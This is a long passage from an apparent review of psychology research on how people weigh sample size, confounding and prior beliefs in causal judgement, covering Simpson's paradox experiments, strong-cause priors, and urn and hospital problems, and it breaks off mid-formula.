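One participant described a strategy that was close to ideal. They used the untreated groups to see whether the gene caused the disease, then estimated the treatment's effect separately for people with and without the gene. They also tried to keep the actual counts in mind, "remembering that small numbers mean loose estimates but this was easy to overlook."

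Many people therefore knew which percentages to compare, but slopes were still low. This makes it less likely that the shortfall comes mainly from misunderstanding the task. People can compare the right percentages without considering how many cases those percentages are based on, and the reports suggest that this was common.

The 29 per cent figure is only a rough measure of how many people used sample size. The question was about patterns and comparisons, and sample size is neither, so some people may have used it without mentioning it. Others may have mentioned it but given it hardly any weight. The paper doesn't compare the slopes of those who mentioned sample size with everyone else's, which would help to separate these possibilities. The people who described a strategy were probably also more careful than the 235 who didn't.

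### Why "confounding" is the wrong word

Kale and colleagues call their second experiment a confounding detection task. They draw an arrow from the gene to the treatment and describe the four graphs as possible "backdoor paths". In standard usage, a backdoor path is a route between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Here, that arrow would mean that the gene influences who gets treated.

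In the simulation, the gene can modify the treatment's effect but does not confound it. According to the method section, half of each sample is treated, and the parameter behind the disputed arrow is the probability that the gene stops the treatment from working. Apart from chance, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to be treated.

In the example data above, when the gene affects both disease and treatment, 212 of 500 untreated people (42.4 per cent) fall ill, compared with 128 of 500 treated people (25.6 per cent). The difference of about 17 percentage points is the correct average effect of the treatment in this population, so someone who had never heard of the gene would still estimate it correctly.

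If every risk stays the same but doctors treat 80 per cent of carriers and only 20 per cent of non-carriers, the treated group consists mostly of high-risk people. About 43 per cent of the treated now fall ill, against 28 per cent of the untreated, so the treatment appears to cause the disease even though it lowers the risk for both carriers and non-carriers. A larger sample would not remove this confounding.

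The two tasks also require readers to check different numbers. Readers can find effect modification by comparing illness rates, but to find confounding by a measured gene they must also notice how many carriers and non-carriers were treated, which in a text table means reading the denominators. In the experiment, the denominators contained no such information.

The experiment shows that people respond too weakly to evidence about which of several graphs produced some data, and that they fall further short of the Bayesian benchmark when samples are larger. This extends the finding about treatment effects to a harder question. The experiment cannot show whether people would notice that a comparison is misleading.

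### When people do have to control for a confounder

In *How multiple causes combine*, Liljeholm (2015) asked 108 students to judge whether allergy medicines caused headaches. At first, two of the medicines were always given together, so their effects were completely confounded. Of 20 patients who took the pair, 16 had a headache, and none of 20 patients who took nothing did. Either medicine, or both, could have caused the headaches. The students were less certain whether a medicine caused headaches, and how strongly, when it was confounded with another than when it was not.

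Liljeholm had already extended causal support to four graphs, using the same kind of formula as the one above for a single arrow. With uniform priors on strength, the formula gives a probability of about 72 per cent that a given medicine in the pair causes headaches, and this would not change with twenty million patients in each group. More patients make the estimate of the pair's strength more precise, but "only this medicine causes headaches" and "only the other one does" fit the data equally well at any sample size.

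A few extra cases can shift the benchmark greatly if they allow the right comparison. In a second phase, 20 patients took one of the medicines alone. In half of the conditions, 16 of them had headaches, which brings the benchmark close to certainty. How people should respond to sample size in this task therefore depends on which comparison the extra cases allow. The students' doubts about confounded medicines suggest that at least some of them noticed that the first phase allowed no comparison.

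Students could easily express uncertainty because "can't tell" was printed on the page. Liljeholm notes that in many earlier experiments, people were willing to rate the strength of a confounded cause when asked for a number. The experiment also included a pair of interacting medicines, one of which acted differently alone than in the pair. Students became less certain about these medicines too, but the Bayesian model accounted only for the uncertainty due to confounding. People may therefore treat confounding and interaction as similar reasons for doubt, though they are different problems.

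In partial confounding, which is more common, two causes tend to occur together but sometimes occur apart. The remedy is to calculate ΔP for one cause separately in cases with and without the other. In Spellman's *Acting as Intuitive Scientists* (1996), the two potential causes were coloured liquids poured on plants, sometimes together, and people watched the effects one case at a time. Their ratings followed the separate ΔPs rather than the overall one.

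Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001), in *Estimating causal strength*, looked for the limits of this ability. In one of their experiments, 40 students turned over 80 index cards, each describing a patient with a tropical disease, to judge whether a new medicine relieved a symptom. The recoveries came out like this:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24/30 (80%) | 2/10 (20%) | 26/40 (65%) |
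| No medicine | 8/10 (80%) | 6/30 (20%) | 14/40 (35%) |
| ΔP | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

This is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within every subgroup. The medicine did nothing for either sex, but it was associated with recovery overall because most of the people who took it were men, and men recovered more often whatever they took.

Waldmann and Hagmayer told half of the students that the medicine was based on a hormone and might affect men and women differently. They also varied whether the cards were sorted by sex or in random order. Students who had both the hint and the sorted cards rated the medicine's effect at 1.6 on average, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 10 (strong effect). The other three groups averaged between 3.6 and 4.9 and did not differ reliably from each other. People controlled for sex when they had a reason to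 and the cards made it easy. Otherwise, most apparently used the overall percentages.

### The same table, different right answers

Dividing the data by a third variable is not always correct. Hernán and Robins's definition requires a confounder to be a common cause, but a variable that the treatment influences can produce exactly the same table as a confounder. Holding such a variable constant may hide a real effect. The central argument of *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox* (Arah, 2008) is that whether to adjust for a third variable is a causal question, for which statistical criteria alone are a poor guide.

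Ordinary people have some grasp of this. In another experiment, Waldmann and Hagmayer gave 96 students without statistical training the same list of 100 cases and changed only the story about the third variable. The overall ΔP was 0.42, but it was zero once the third variable was held constant. When the story made that variable an alternative cause of the effect, the average rating was 3.3 out of 10. When the story made it a second effect of the cause, or placed it before or after the pair in a causal chain, the averages ranged from 5.6 to 6.7. The students mostly adjusted for the third variable only when they should have. None of the participants in these experiments noticed that the data contained a paradox.

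No sample would have been large enough to tell from that table which story was true. More cases with the same percentages would have made each answer more precise under its own graph, but choosing between the graphs would still have required outside knowledge.

There is a twist in the experiment where people controlled best. Thirty-six students judged whether irradiation improved tropical fruit. It seemed to help overall, with 16 of 40 irradiated samples in good condition against 8 of 40 others. Those who had learned that the list contained two kinds of fruit, which irradiation might affect differently, reversed the verdict. Their average rating was −4.3 on a scale from −10 to 10, while students who saw the same groups labelled as the work of two investigators gave 5.2. (Half of the students saw mirror-image data, and the averages allow for that.)

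The reversal was what the philosophers recommend, but it rested on very few cases. For one fruit, 16 of 36 irradiated samples were good, compared with 3 of 4 others. For the other fruit, the figures were 0 of 4 and 5 of 36. If irradiation did nothing, chance would produce gaps at least that large, in that direction, about 27 per cent of the time for the first fruit and 57 per cent for the second. The students made the right comparison but seem to have taken its percentages more or less at face value. They were rating strength, so they did not have to answer zero, but a cautious estimate would have been much closer to it. Dividing data into subgroups shrinks the sample behind each comparison, so someone who neglects sample size can control for a confounder correctly and still reach far too firm a conclusion.

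### Has anyone varied the sample size?

Waldmann and Hagmayer used 80 cases in two experiments and 100 in the third, and Liljeholm showed 20 patients of each kind. None of these experiments with confounding varied sample size, and the experiment that did vary it had no confounding. The closest thing to an exception is Schaller's work on non-causal puzzles, in which people compare two players or two groups. It suggests that sample size may be one of several things that affect whether people allow for a third variable.

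*VISPUR* (2023) describes software for exposing misleading associations, and reports an experiment on 21 people that compared this way of showing data with a contingency table with bar charts. Participants judged, for instance, whether the link between taking application training and getting into college was spurious. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated conditions* (2025) reports that telling people about random assignment did not weaken their illusions that a treatment worked. Random assignment separates a fair comparison from a confounded one, so the result suggests that people make little use of how patients came to be treated, but only weakly, because such illusions also arise for reasons unrelated to confounding.

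An experiment based on the medicine table could study both problems at once. Suppose one group of people saw the 80 patients and another saw 800 with the same percentages. For people who ignore sex, half of chi-square, the rough substitute for causal support, rises from 3.6 to 36, so the useless medicine should go from seeming probably effective to seeming certainly effective. For people who hold sex constant, causal support should fall by only about 1.2. The larger sample would therefore make the two kinds of people disagree much more. Neglecting sample size usually makes judgements less accurate, but among people who overlooked the confounder, those who responded least to the extra patients would be the least wrong.

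## Could different prior expectations make the human answers reasonable?

Under the benchmark's uniform priors, a medicine is as likely, before any data are seen, to cause headaches in 2 per cent of patients as in 98 per cent. People may well expect something else, so an answer that looks wrong against the benchmark could be right given their own priors.

Lu and colleagues developed a detailed version of this defence. They proposed that people have a "sparse and strong" prior, meaning that people expect causes to be few and strong, even in areas they know nothing about. They attributed this prior to a preference for simple explanations. One cause that reliably produces an effect is a simpler explanation than several that each produce it occasionally.

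### A prior for few, strong causes

As before, w₀ is the strength of the background causes and w₁ the strength of the candidate. For a candidate that may produce the effect, the prior is

P(w₀, w₁) ∝ e^(−αw₀ − α(1 − w₁)) + e^(−α(1 − w₀) − αw₁)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term is largest when w₀ is 0 and w₁ is 1, so that the candidate does all the work. The second is largest when the background does all of it. The parameter α controls how steeply the probability falls away from these two peaks, and at α = 0 the prior is uniform. Lu and colleagues used α = 5, which makes a pair of middling causes, each with a strength of 0.5, about 74 times less probable than either peak.

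A preventive candidate does not compete with the background, because there is nothing to prevent unless the background produces the effect. Its prior therefore assumes a strong background, and peaks where the candidate always prevents the effect or never does:

P(w₀, w₁) ∝ e^(−α(1 − w₀) − α(1 − w₁)) + e^(−α(1 − w₀) − αw₁)

These formulas are for strength judgements. For structure judgements, Lu and colleagues multiply the prior by e^(−β(1 − w₁)), which favours strong candidates regardless of the background cause's strength. They reason that the simplest graph has no arrow from the candidate, so people will add one only if the candidate is strong enough to justify it.

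Setting β to 20 is a drastic assumption. For a cause that produces the effect, the two parameters together give about 95 per cent of the prior probability to strengths above 0.88. The term for a candidate that does nothing accounts for only about 1 per cent. Someone with this prior believes, in effect, that a medicine either has nothing to do with headaches or causes them nearly every time.

### Ratings for 16 and 64 patients

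Lu and colleagues tested the prior on structure judgements in their third experiment. (In their first, which used DNA strands, sample size made practically no difference to strength ratings.) Fifty-three students looked at pictures of allergy patients with and without a mineral. About half rated how likely it was that the mineral produced headaches, and the rest rated how likely it was that the mineral relieved them, from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 100 (extremely likely). Each student saw eight patterns of data, once with 16 patients and once with 64.

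The average rating was 59.1 for the small samples and 66.9 for the large ones, a statistically reliable but small rise. If the ratings are read as probabilities, their log odds are 0.37 and 0.70. For comparison, causal support rises by nearly 8 if a quarter of the treated patients and none of the untreated ones have headaches.

Strength and the rate of headaches without the mineral both mattered much more to the students. The model with the sparse-and-strong prior correlated .92 with the average ratings, against .70 for causal support with uniform priors and .66 for chi-square. When few patients could show an effect, students rated a preventive mineral higher than a producing one with mirror-image data in nine of ten comparisons. The sparse-and-strong model matched this pattern, whereas uniform priors predict no difference.

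But the fit is weaker evidence than it looks, since Lu and colleagues chose the value of β that best matched these same ratings. With the β factor alone, and no preference for few causes, the model's predictions correlated .90 with the ratings. *Modeling Causal Learning Using Bayesian Generic Priors on Generative and Preventive Powers* (Lu, Yuille and colleagues, 2006) had already analysed the experiment with a rather different prior, which had α = 30, no β, and a single peak for preventive causes. That version fit just as well, correlating .94 with the ratings. The data therefore support some preference for strong causes, but they do little to show what form it takes.

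### Eight patients against sixty-four

The fourth experiment compared the effects of strength and sample size. Each of 107 students judged a single medicine, so nobody could compare a large sample with a small one. Students chose between "absolutely no influence on headache" and "produces headache", then rated their confidence out of 100. Lu and colleagues counted confidence in "no influence" as negative, giving a scale from −100 to 100 with zero as neutral.

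Two groups of students saw a medicine with the strongest possible effect, tested on a small sample. All eight treated patients had headaches, compared with none or two of the eight untreated patients. The other two groups saw a weaker medicine tested on 64 treated and 64 untreated patients. Average confidence in a link was 76.5 for the strong medicines, reaching 85 when the counts were 8/8 and 0/8, and 51.3 for the weak ones.

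According to Lu and colleagues, uniform priors wrongly predict a confidence below 50 for that last table. Across the four tables, people's answers correlated −.16 with the uniform model's predictions and .82 with the sparse-and-strong model's. This time they left β at its earlier value, which makes the test fairer, although four points are very few for a correlation.

The claim about uniform priors is hard to reconcile with a confidence below 50, though. Causal support for 8/8 against 0/8 is about 8.0, or odds of about 3,000 to 1, so someone who started at even odds should be more than 99.9 per cent sure of a link.

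It comes from converting causal support, which has no upper limit, into ratings. The appendices to the 2008 paper define the likelihoods and priors but give no rule for this step. The 2006 report uses a "best-fitting power transformation", as Griffiths and Tenenbaum had. This is a reasonable way to compare patterns, but the rescaled values no longer correspond to probabilities. A support of 8.0 looks low because another table in the set has a support of 15.2.

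The results change without the transformation. The table below gives causal support for the four data sets and the probability of a link for a reader who starts at even odds. The last two columns come from putting α = 5 and β = 20 into the published formulas.

| Headaches with medicine | Headaches without | Support, uniform prior | Probability | Support, strong-cause prior | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
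| 8/8 | 0/8 | 8.0 | Over 99.9% | 11.7 | Over 99.9% |
| 8/8 | 2/8 | 4.5 | 98.9% | 7.0 | 99.9% |
| 16/64 | 0/64 | 8.7 | Over 99.9% | −4.6 | 1% |
| 48/64 | 16/64 | 15.2 | Over 99.9% | 12.5 | Over 99.9% |

With uniform priors, all four tables make a link almost certain. These priors can therefore explain the students' confidence after eight treated patients, and 85 is if anything slightly cautious. They don't explain why confidence averaged only 51 in the samples of 64. If the scale runs evenly from certainty of no link to certainty of a link, 51 corresponds to a probability of about 76 per cent.

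The strong-cause prior predicts doubt about 16/64 against 0/64, but far too much. Taken literally, it implies that a neutral reader should become almost sure that the medicine does not cause headaches, even though 16 patients had one with it and nobody had one without it. This is because, under this prior, a cause of headaches would have affected nearly all 64. Averaged over the two large samples, the predicted confidence is about 1, compared with nearly 100 under uniform priors. The students' 51 lies halfway between. Neither prior reproduces the human answers as probabilities, but the sparse-and-strong model matches more of their pattern.

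### Can a prior explain flat answers in large samples?

Prior doubt that a link exists changes only the intercept, as with the invented respondent Ben. Such doubt could therefore explain some of the bias against treatments in the voting task, but not slopes far below one.

A prior on strength, by contrast, changes causal support itself, because it sets the weight of each possible strength in the average over strengths. In a small sample, many strengths fit the data, and the prior can change the result in complicated ways. In a large sample, only strengths close to the best-fitting ones still matter, so replacing the uniform prior multiplies the probability of the data by roughly the new prior's density at those strengths. On the log scale this is again an added amount, and it depends on the percentages in the table but hardly at all on the number of cases.

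The pattern that the strong-cause prior penalises so heavily shows this. Suppose a quarter of the treated patients and none of the untreated ones have headaches, and the groups get larger:

| Patients per group | Support, uniform prior | Support, strong-cause prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 | −9.3 | 10.1 |
| 64 | 8.7 | −4.6 | 13.3 |
| 128 | 20.2 | 6.5 | 13.8 |
| 500 | 90 | 76 | 14 |

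Between 16 and 64 patients, the strong-cause prior reduces the rise in support from 7.8 to 4.7. Lu and colleagues tested this range, and their explanation is somewhat persuasive there. Between 64 and 128 patients, the two columns rise by nearly the same amount. With 1,000 patients, 500 in each group, the prior no longer makes any practical difference. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the data will eventually swamp the prior as the sample grows.

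When an effect is weaker, even a thousand cases may not outweigh the prior. In the voting task, a treatment that prevented 20 per cent of illnesses in a sample of 1,000 should have received 89 of the 100 votes under uniform priors. Applying the strong-cause prior to the treatment's strength would lower the log odds by more than 10 and leave the treatment with almost no votes. Someone who believed that any treatment with a real effect works in nearly every case would therefore be right to dismiss it.

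But that answer is also extreme, and participants with low slopes gave moderate ones. For a treatment that prevented 40 per cent of illnesses in a sample of 1,500, the same prior would subtract about 10 from a support of 21, leaving odds of tens of thousands to one. A reader with this prior should therefore go from firm disbelief in weak treatments to near certainty about stronger ones. A strength prior shifts the point where disbelief turns to belief, but the experiments found that belief moved too little on both sides of that point.

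A plateau could also be reasonable if people expect that there are explanations they haven't considered. Hullman doubts that people naturally treat a short list of explanations as complete. If shown that shark attacks rise with ice cream sales, she would not know how long to brainstorm before concluding that she had thought of every cause. Suppose a reader assigns a 45 per cent probability to the treatment working, 45 per cent to it being useless, and 10 per cent to a flaw in the trial that would produce the same percentages at any sample size. A huge favourable sample would rule out a useless treatment but not the flaw, so belief in the treatment would level off at 45/55, or 82 per cent, however many patients were added.

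Suspecting an unlisted explanation can be good judgement in real life, because more data does not remove confounding. In the voting task, however, it went against the instructions, which said that the listed explanations were the only plausible ones. If people had this suspicion, their votes should follow the benchmark closely while the evidence is weak and flatten only near the ceiling. A suspicion of this size would barely affect answers for samples of 100, where causal support for the simulated treatments was typically between about −1 and 1.

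### Measuring what people expect

A prior inferred from people's judgements may fit those judgements simply because it was derived from them, so it helps to measure expectations separately. Lu and colleagues did this for the background rate. They told 81 volunteers that a company was about to test whether a medicine produced, or prevented, an invented condition called malosis. Before seeing any data, the volunteers estimated how many of 100 randomly selected people already had it. The average was 7.9 if the medicine might produce malosis and 22.4 if it might prevent it. In a second study, 115 students made similar estimates about a gene, and the averages were 25.2 and 44.1 respectively.

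The difference is in the direction that the sparse-and-strong prior predicts, but the levels are far from what it predicts. With α = 5, the prior has an average background strength of 0.5 for producing causes and 0.81 for preventing ones. Lu and colleagues did not try to model the levels, reasoning that people without data may rely on other strategies.

The strength of the candidate cause matters more for sample size. *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships* (Yeung and Griffiths, 2015) measured people's expectations about this strength with a method called iterated learning. The 432 participants saw how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on without a protein, and how many of another 16 did with it. They then estimated the strength of the background and of the protein. The computer treated these estimates as the true strengths, used them to generate a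 new random data set, and showed it to the same person later. Each participant went through four such chains of 12 rounds, with different starting values.

The method works because a prior pulls every estimate a little towards itself. Over repeated rounds, this pull accumulates and the influence of the starting data fades. If people draw their estimates from the correct posterior distribution, the distribution of their answers will eventually match the prior exactly.

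By the final round, the average estimate of the protein's strength was about 80 out of 100, whether the protein was said to turn the gene on or off and whether the chain had started at 30 or 70. People seem to expect a strong candidate cause. But they expected one even when the background was also strong, which contradicts the idea that one strong cause makes another less likely. Yeung and Griffiths also found raised probabilities wherever both strengths were close to 0 or 1, as if people expected causes to work always or never. A model with these measured priors compared well with other models on a large new set of strength judgements.

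The measured prior is also much less extreme than the one Lu and colleagues fitted to structure judgements, which has an average strength of about 96. The estimates in the final round had a standard deviation of about 33 points, so weak causes remained plausible. If this prior made a strength of 0.25 only a tenth as probable as the uniform prior does, causal support for 16/64 against 0/64 would fall by 2.3, from 8.7 to 6.4, and the probability of a link would still be 99.8 per cent. A prior that unfavourable to weak causes cannot justify much doubt about a link in a sample of 64, let alone one of 1,000.

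These measurements have three weaknesses. The proof that the chains end at the prior assumes that people update by Bayes' rule, and the experiments on sample size suggest that they don't. After 12 rounds, the background estimates still differed by about 20 points depending on where the chain began, so they had not settled. The participants were also estimating the strength of a link, while β is supposed to capture an extra preference that appears only when people ask whether a link exists.

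Even an accurately measured prior would show only that people's answers are consistent with their expectations. Whether those expectations are sensible depends on the world. Lu and colleagues defend the expectation of few, strong causes by appealing to the limits of the mind, since each additional cause takes effort to track and strong causes are the most informative. They acknowledge the objection that the world may contain many weak causes, which is a serious one in medicine. A reader who dismissed every treatment that helped only a quarter of patients would be consistent but would reject many useful treatments.

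### Beliefs about particular causes

All of these priors are generic: they apply to any cause and effect. People also have beliefs about particular causes, and those can matter more. Lu and colleagues discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds learned that toys called "blickets" set off a machine. After a block had set it off three times in a row, 97 per cent of the children agreed that the block was a blicket. Uniform priors give this conclusion a support of only 0.82, while the sparse-and-strong model gives 7.48. But that model also assumes that the machine does not go off by itself, as the experimenters' instructions implied. This assumption alone raises support from 0.82 to 5.48, so most of the children's confidence can be explained without a general preference for strong causes.

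Wang, Borland, Peck and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, measured this kind of belief for 56 pairs of concepts. Without showing data, they asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much an increase in one thing would cause an increase in the other. The pairs ranged from alcohol consumption and liver disorders to margarine consumption and the divorce rate in Maine. The average ratings from 92 participants varied widely between pairs.

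In a second study, people judged the same pairs of variables after seeing charts that showed associations of different strengths. Their earlier beliefs sometimes raised and sometimes lowered how much causation they saw in a chart, and also affected how confident they were. Under Bayes' rule, prior beliefs should have some influence of this sort. An association between margarine and divorce should not persuade anyone of causation as easily as one between alcohol and liver disease, particularly when the chart shows only a correlation. The study examined the strength of the association and the type of chart, not the number of cases, so it leaves open whether people who hold such beliefs give them up at the right rate.

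Kale and colleagues avoided most of this problem by leaving the treatment, the gene and the disease unnamed, though participants could still have had opinions about new treatments in general. Lee, Chow and colleagues raise the same problem for research on illusory causation, where the standard procedure assumes that participants begin with no beliefs about how the cue and the outcome are related. Their method asks people for a distribution of beliefs about the relationship instead of a single rating. An experimenter who collected such a distribution from each participant before showing the data could calculate a separate benchmark for each person. If sensitivity to sample size remained low against these personal benchmarks, prior expectations could no longer be the reason.

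## Is the gap specific to causes, and what in the mind could produce it?

Expectations about causal strength can explain a weak response to data only when people have to guess how strong a cause might be. But people also respond too weakly to sample size in problems about births, coins and urns, where the experimenter states every probability the benchmark needs. At least part of the explanation must therefore lie outside causal reasoning.

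The best-known example is the hospital problem, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1972. Participants were asked to compare a hospital with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and to say which records more days on which at least 60 per cent of the babies are boys. The smaller hospital does, because proportions vary more in small samples. Such days occur about 30 per cent of the time with 15 births and about 12 per cent with 45. More than half of the participants answered "about the same", and the rest divided about equally between the two hospitals.

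Kahneman and Tversky also asked people how likely each possible proportion of heads was. The median person put the chance of 45 to 55 per cent heads at about one in five, whether the coin was flipped 10, 100 or 1,000 times (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2014, *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers*). That is roughly right for 10 flips, but with 1,000 flips the proportion will almost certainly fall in that range.

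The form of the question causes some of this, because people tend to spread probability over whatever categories they see. When another researcher asked about 100 births using much narrower categories, people gave "fewer than 46 boys" a probability of 3 per cent, although the correct figure is 18 per cent. Others had given 1 per cent to "0 to 5 boys", which practically never happens. But the hospital problem has no such categories, and several dozen later studies of it have found the same error.

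### Urns, decks and coins

In the hospital problem, people predict what a known process will produce. In causal judgement they infer the process from the data, as they do in the experiments that the psychologist Ward Edwards and his students began in the 1960s. In a typical experiment, 70 per cent of the chips in one urn are red, and 70 per cent of the chips in another are blue. The experimenter picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red urn at 70 or 80 per cent. The correct answer is 97 per cent. Edwards called this conservatism, meaning that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough.

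With two mirror-image urns and even starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

log odds = (a − b) × log [θ / (1 − θ)]

where a and b are the numbers of chips of each colour and θ is the share of the more common colour in each urn. Only the difference between the two counts matters. Two red chips out of two are therefore exactly as good evidence as 51 out of 100, which few people find intuitive.

Kahneman and Tversky tested this with decks of cards. Two thirds of the cards in one deck bore one mark, and two thirds of the cards in the other deck bore a different one. Separate groups of people saw samples of different sizes, always with the marks in a ratio of two to one:

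| Cards with each mark | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% |

Later experiments have mostly found a weak response to sample size instead of none. Griffin and Tversky (2012), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, a chapter that first appeared as a paper in 1992, separated two components of the evidence. Its strength is how lopsided the sample is, or (a − b)/n. Its weight is the sample size, n. They gave students twelve problems about a coin that favoured one side by three to two, with samples of 3 to 33 flips, and fitted the answers with

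log odds of the answer = constant × strength^s × n^w

Under Bayes' rule, the exponents for strength and sample size are both 1. Griffin and Tversky reported 0.81 for strength and 0.31 for sample size. With an exponent of 0.31, ten times as much data only doubles the log odds instead of multiplying them by ten. A later reanalysis of their published medians gave 1.02 and 0.17, which makes the neglect of sample size look worse.

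A meta-analysis of 16 papers on urn problems found exponents of 0.85 for strength and 0.41 for sample size. It also plotted people's log odds against the correct log odds, much as the linear-in-log-odds model does for causal judgements. The slope was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. All nine papers that varied only the sample size found that people fell further short of the correct answer with larger samples. These slopes resemble those in the voting tasks about treatments and genes, although the urn problems required no causal judgement.

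The distinction between strength and weight can also explain why Edwards found people too cautious, while Tversky and Kahneman had found in 1971 that researchers were far too confident that their results would replicate. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, attributes both findings to the same bias. Edwards's participants saw large samples that were only moderately lopsided, which leads to underconfidence. The researchers were judging fairly large effects in small samples, which leads to overconfidence. A warm letter of recommendation from someone who hardly knows the candidate can also make readers overconfident.

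The same bias could explain why the students in Lu and colleagues' fourth experiment were more confident of a link after seeing a perfect effect in eight treated patients than after seeing a weaker effect in 64.

### Chart readers and 750,000 people

In urn problems, people may not believe the prior that the experimenter states. Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, avoided this problem by measuring each reader's own prior and calculating a separate benchmark from it. They asked 800 crowdworkers what they believed about a proportion, showed them a chart, and asked again. Half saw results from a survey of 158 people and judged what proportion of women in the technology industry felt that mental health often affected their work. The other half saw data on 750,000 residents of assisted living centres and judged what proportion had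 dementia.

Participants expressed their beliefs in one of four ways. Some typed several possible values and their confidence in each, and others gave the same information by clicking on a chart. A third group gave a best guess and the probability that the true value was close to it. The fourth group placed 100 balls in bins to show how likely they thought each range of values was.

People who saw the large data set remained far more uncertain than they should have been, whichever method they used. Kim and colleagues repeated the study with the sizes swapped to check that the topic was not responsible, so the technology survey had 720,000 people and the dementia data had 150. The excess uncertainty then appeared for the technology survey instead of the dementia data.

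They also calculated how much data each person's change of belief implied. A belief about a proportion can be as precise as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Someone whose belief was worth 30 cases before the chart and 80 after it has responded as if the chart showed 50. The median implied sample was 41 for the survey of 158 and 52 for the data on 750,000. (The averages were higher, at 212 and 360.)

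The chart's design probably exaggerated the problem, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Each icon in the dementia chart stood for 600 residents, so the picture didn't show how large the sample was. But 750,000 residents make 1,250 icons, so even someone who took each icon for one person should have responded to far more than 52 cases.

### Where people use sample size well

People do better with very small samples. In the meta-analysis, the ratio of people's log odds to the correct value averaged 0.98 for samples of three and 1.06 for samples of five. The average was lower for samples of one, two, four and six, so small samples don't guarantee accuracy, but all of these averages were much closer to correct than people's judgements with 60 cards.

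People also do better when the question makes the logic obvious. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel changed the hospital problem so that the hospitals had 15 and 5 births a day, and asked which had more days when every baby was a boy. More than half of the participants correctly chose the smaller hospital. In further versions, more people answered correctly as the percentage of boys in the question became more extreme.

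In another experiment, students considered two military registration centres, one registering 25 men a day and the other 100. Only 8 per cent correctly chose the smaller centre when asked which would have more days with an average height above six feet. But 59 per cent correctly chose the larger when asked which centre's average would be closer to the national average on a given day. Many people evidently know that larger samples are more accurate but do not infer that extreme averages are therefore rarer in them.

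*Inferring an unobservable population size from observable samples* reports on a different task, in which people estimated the size of a population they could not see in full. Their estimates were accurate when the samples indicated a large population but systematically wrong when the samples indicated a small one, and confidence was highest where accuracy was worst. These results show that people can sometimes infer a quantity from samples, but they give less reason to think that people know how confident to be.

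Some people have a mistaken intuition about sample size. Bar-Hillel described two urns, one with 10 beads and the other with 100, both with the same unknown mixture of colours. People chose whether nine draws from the small urn or fifteen from the large one would be a better guide to the majority colour, with each bead put back before the next draw. Fifteen draws are better, but 72 of 110 people preferred nine from the small urn. They apparently cared about the size of the sample relative to the urn. A reader with this intuition might be unimpressed by a trial of a thousand patients because millions of people have the disease.

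### Judging by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge by resemblance, which they called representativeness. A sample that is two thirds red looks more like an urn that is 70 per cent red than one that is 30 per cent red, and the degree of resemblance determines the answer. On this account the number of chips plays no part, so answers should not change as samples grow if the proportion of red chips stays the same.

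The deck problem fits this almost perfectly. It also fits an even simpler rule, which is to report the proportion in the sample. That proportion was two thirds, or 67 per cent, which is close to all three medians. When five sixths of the cards in each deck carried its main mark, the same samples should have been much more convincing, but the median answer was still 70 per cent.

Elsewhere the rule is too extreme, since most experiments find some response to sample size. This could be because some people ignore sample size and others use it well. In one urn experiment, about two fifths of the participants seemed to report the sample proportion, whatever the sample size. Averaging their answers with those of people who use sample size well would show a weak response that hardly anyone has. An exponent fitted to group medians, like Griffin and Tversky's, can't reveal such a mixture.

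If people judged by resemblance, they should also draw unusually strong conclusions when a sample's proportion exactly matches that of one urn. Some experiments found this and others didn't. In the meta-analysis the effect was close to zero, though the estimate was imprecise. So some people judge by resemblance, and perhaps many do at first, but it doesn't explain the general pattern.

### Not believing in the law of large numbers

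According to the law of large numbers, the proportion in a random sample almost surely approaches the true probability as the sample grows. Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond model a person who doesn't fully believe this. Suppose the true share of red chips is θ. The person reasons as if each sample had a rate of its own, β, which is θ on average but may be higher or lower, and as if every chip in the sample came up red with probability β. In the version with numbers, β has a beta distribution:

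β ~ Beta(θψ, (1 − θ)ψ)

The smaller ψ is, the further β strays from θ. Benjamin and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that ψ is between 7 and 15. They use the model to represent a feeling that even a huge sample may not look like its source, and do not suppose that anyone thinks the contents of the urn change.

The person then applies Bayes' rule correctly to these mistaken expectations. Take one urn with 60 per cent red chips, another with 40 per cent, and ψ = 10. After a red and b blue chips, the beta functions simplify to

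perceived likelihood ratio = (a + 4)(a + 5) / [(b + 4)(b + 5)]

whereas the correct ratio is 1.5^(a − b). For one red chip, both formulas give 1.5, so the person makes no mistake with a single observation. If 60 per cent of the chips are red in every sample, the two then separate:

| Sample | Correct probability of the mostly red urn | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 2 blue | 60% | 57% |
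| 6 red, 4 blue | 69% | 60% |
| 12 red, 8 blue | 84% | 64% |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 99.97% | 68% |
| 600 red, 400 blue | Near certainty | 69% |

In the limit, the ratio is (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, which gives a probability of 69 per cent from even odds. A Bayesian would reach this after ten chips. Someone who started with odds of more than 2.25 to 1 against the mostly red urn would not come to favour it however many chips they saw. The ceiling depends on how different the urns are. With shares of 80 and 20 per cent, the ceiling is 99.98 per cent, so disbelief in the law does little harm there.

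The model also reproduces the preference for lopsided samples. Two red chips out of two and five out of eight are equally good evidence, and both should give 69 per cent. The model gives 68 per cent for the first and 62 per cent for the second.

The variance of β is θ(1 − θ)/(ψ + 1), the same as for the proportion in an ordinary random sample of ψ + 1 cases. In this sense, n cases are worth only

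n(ψ + 1) / (n + ψ)

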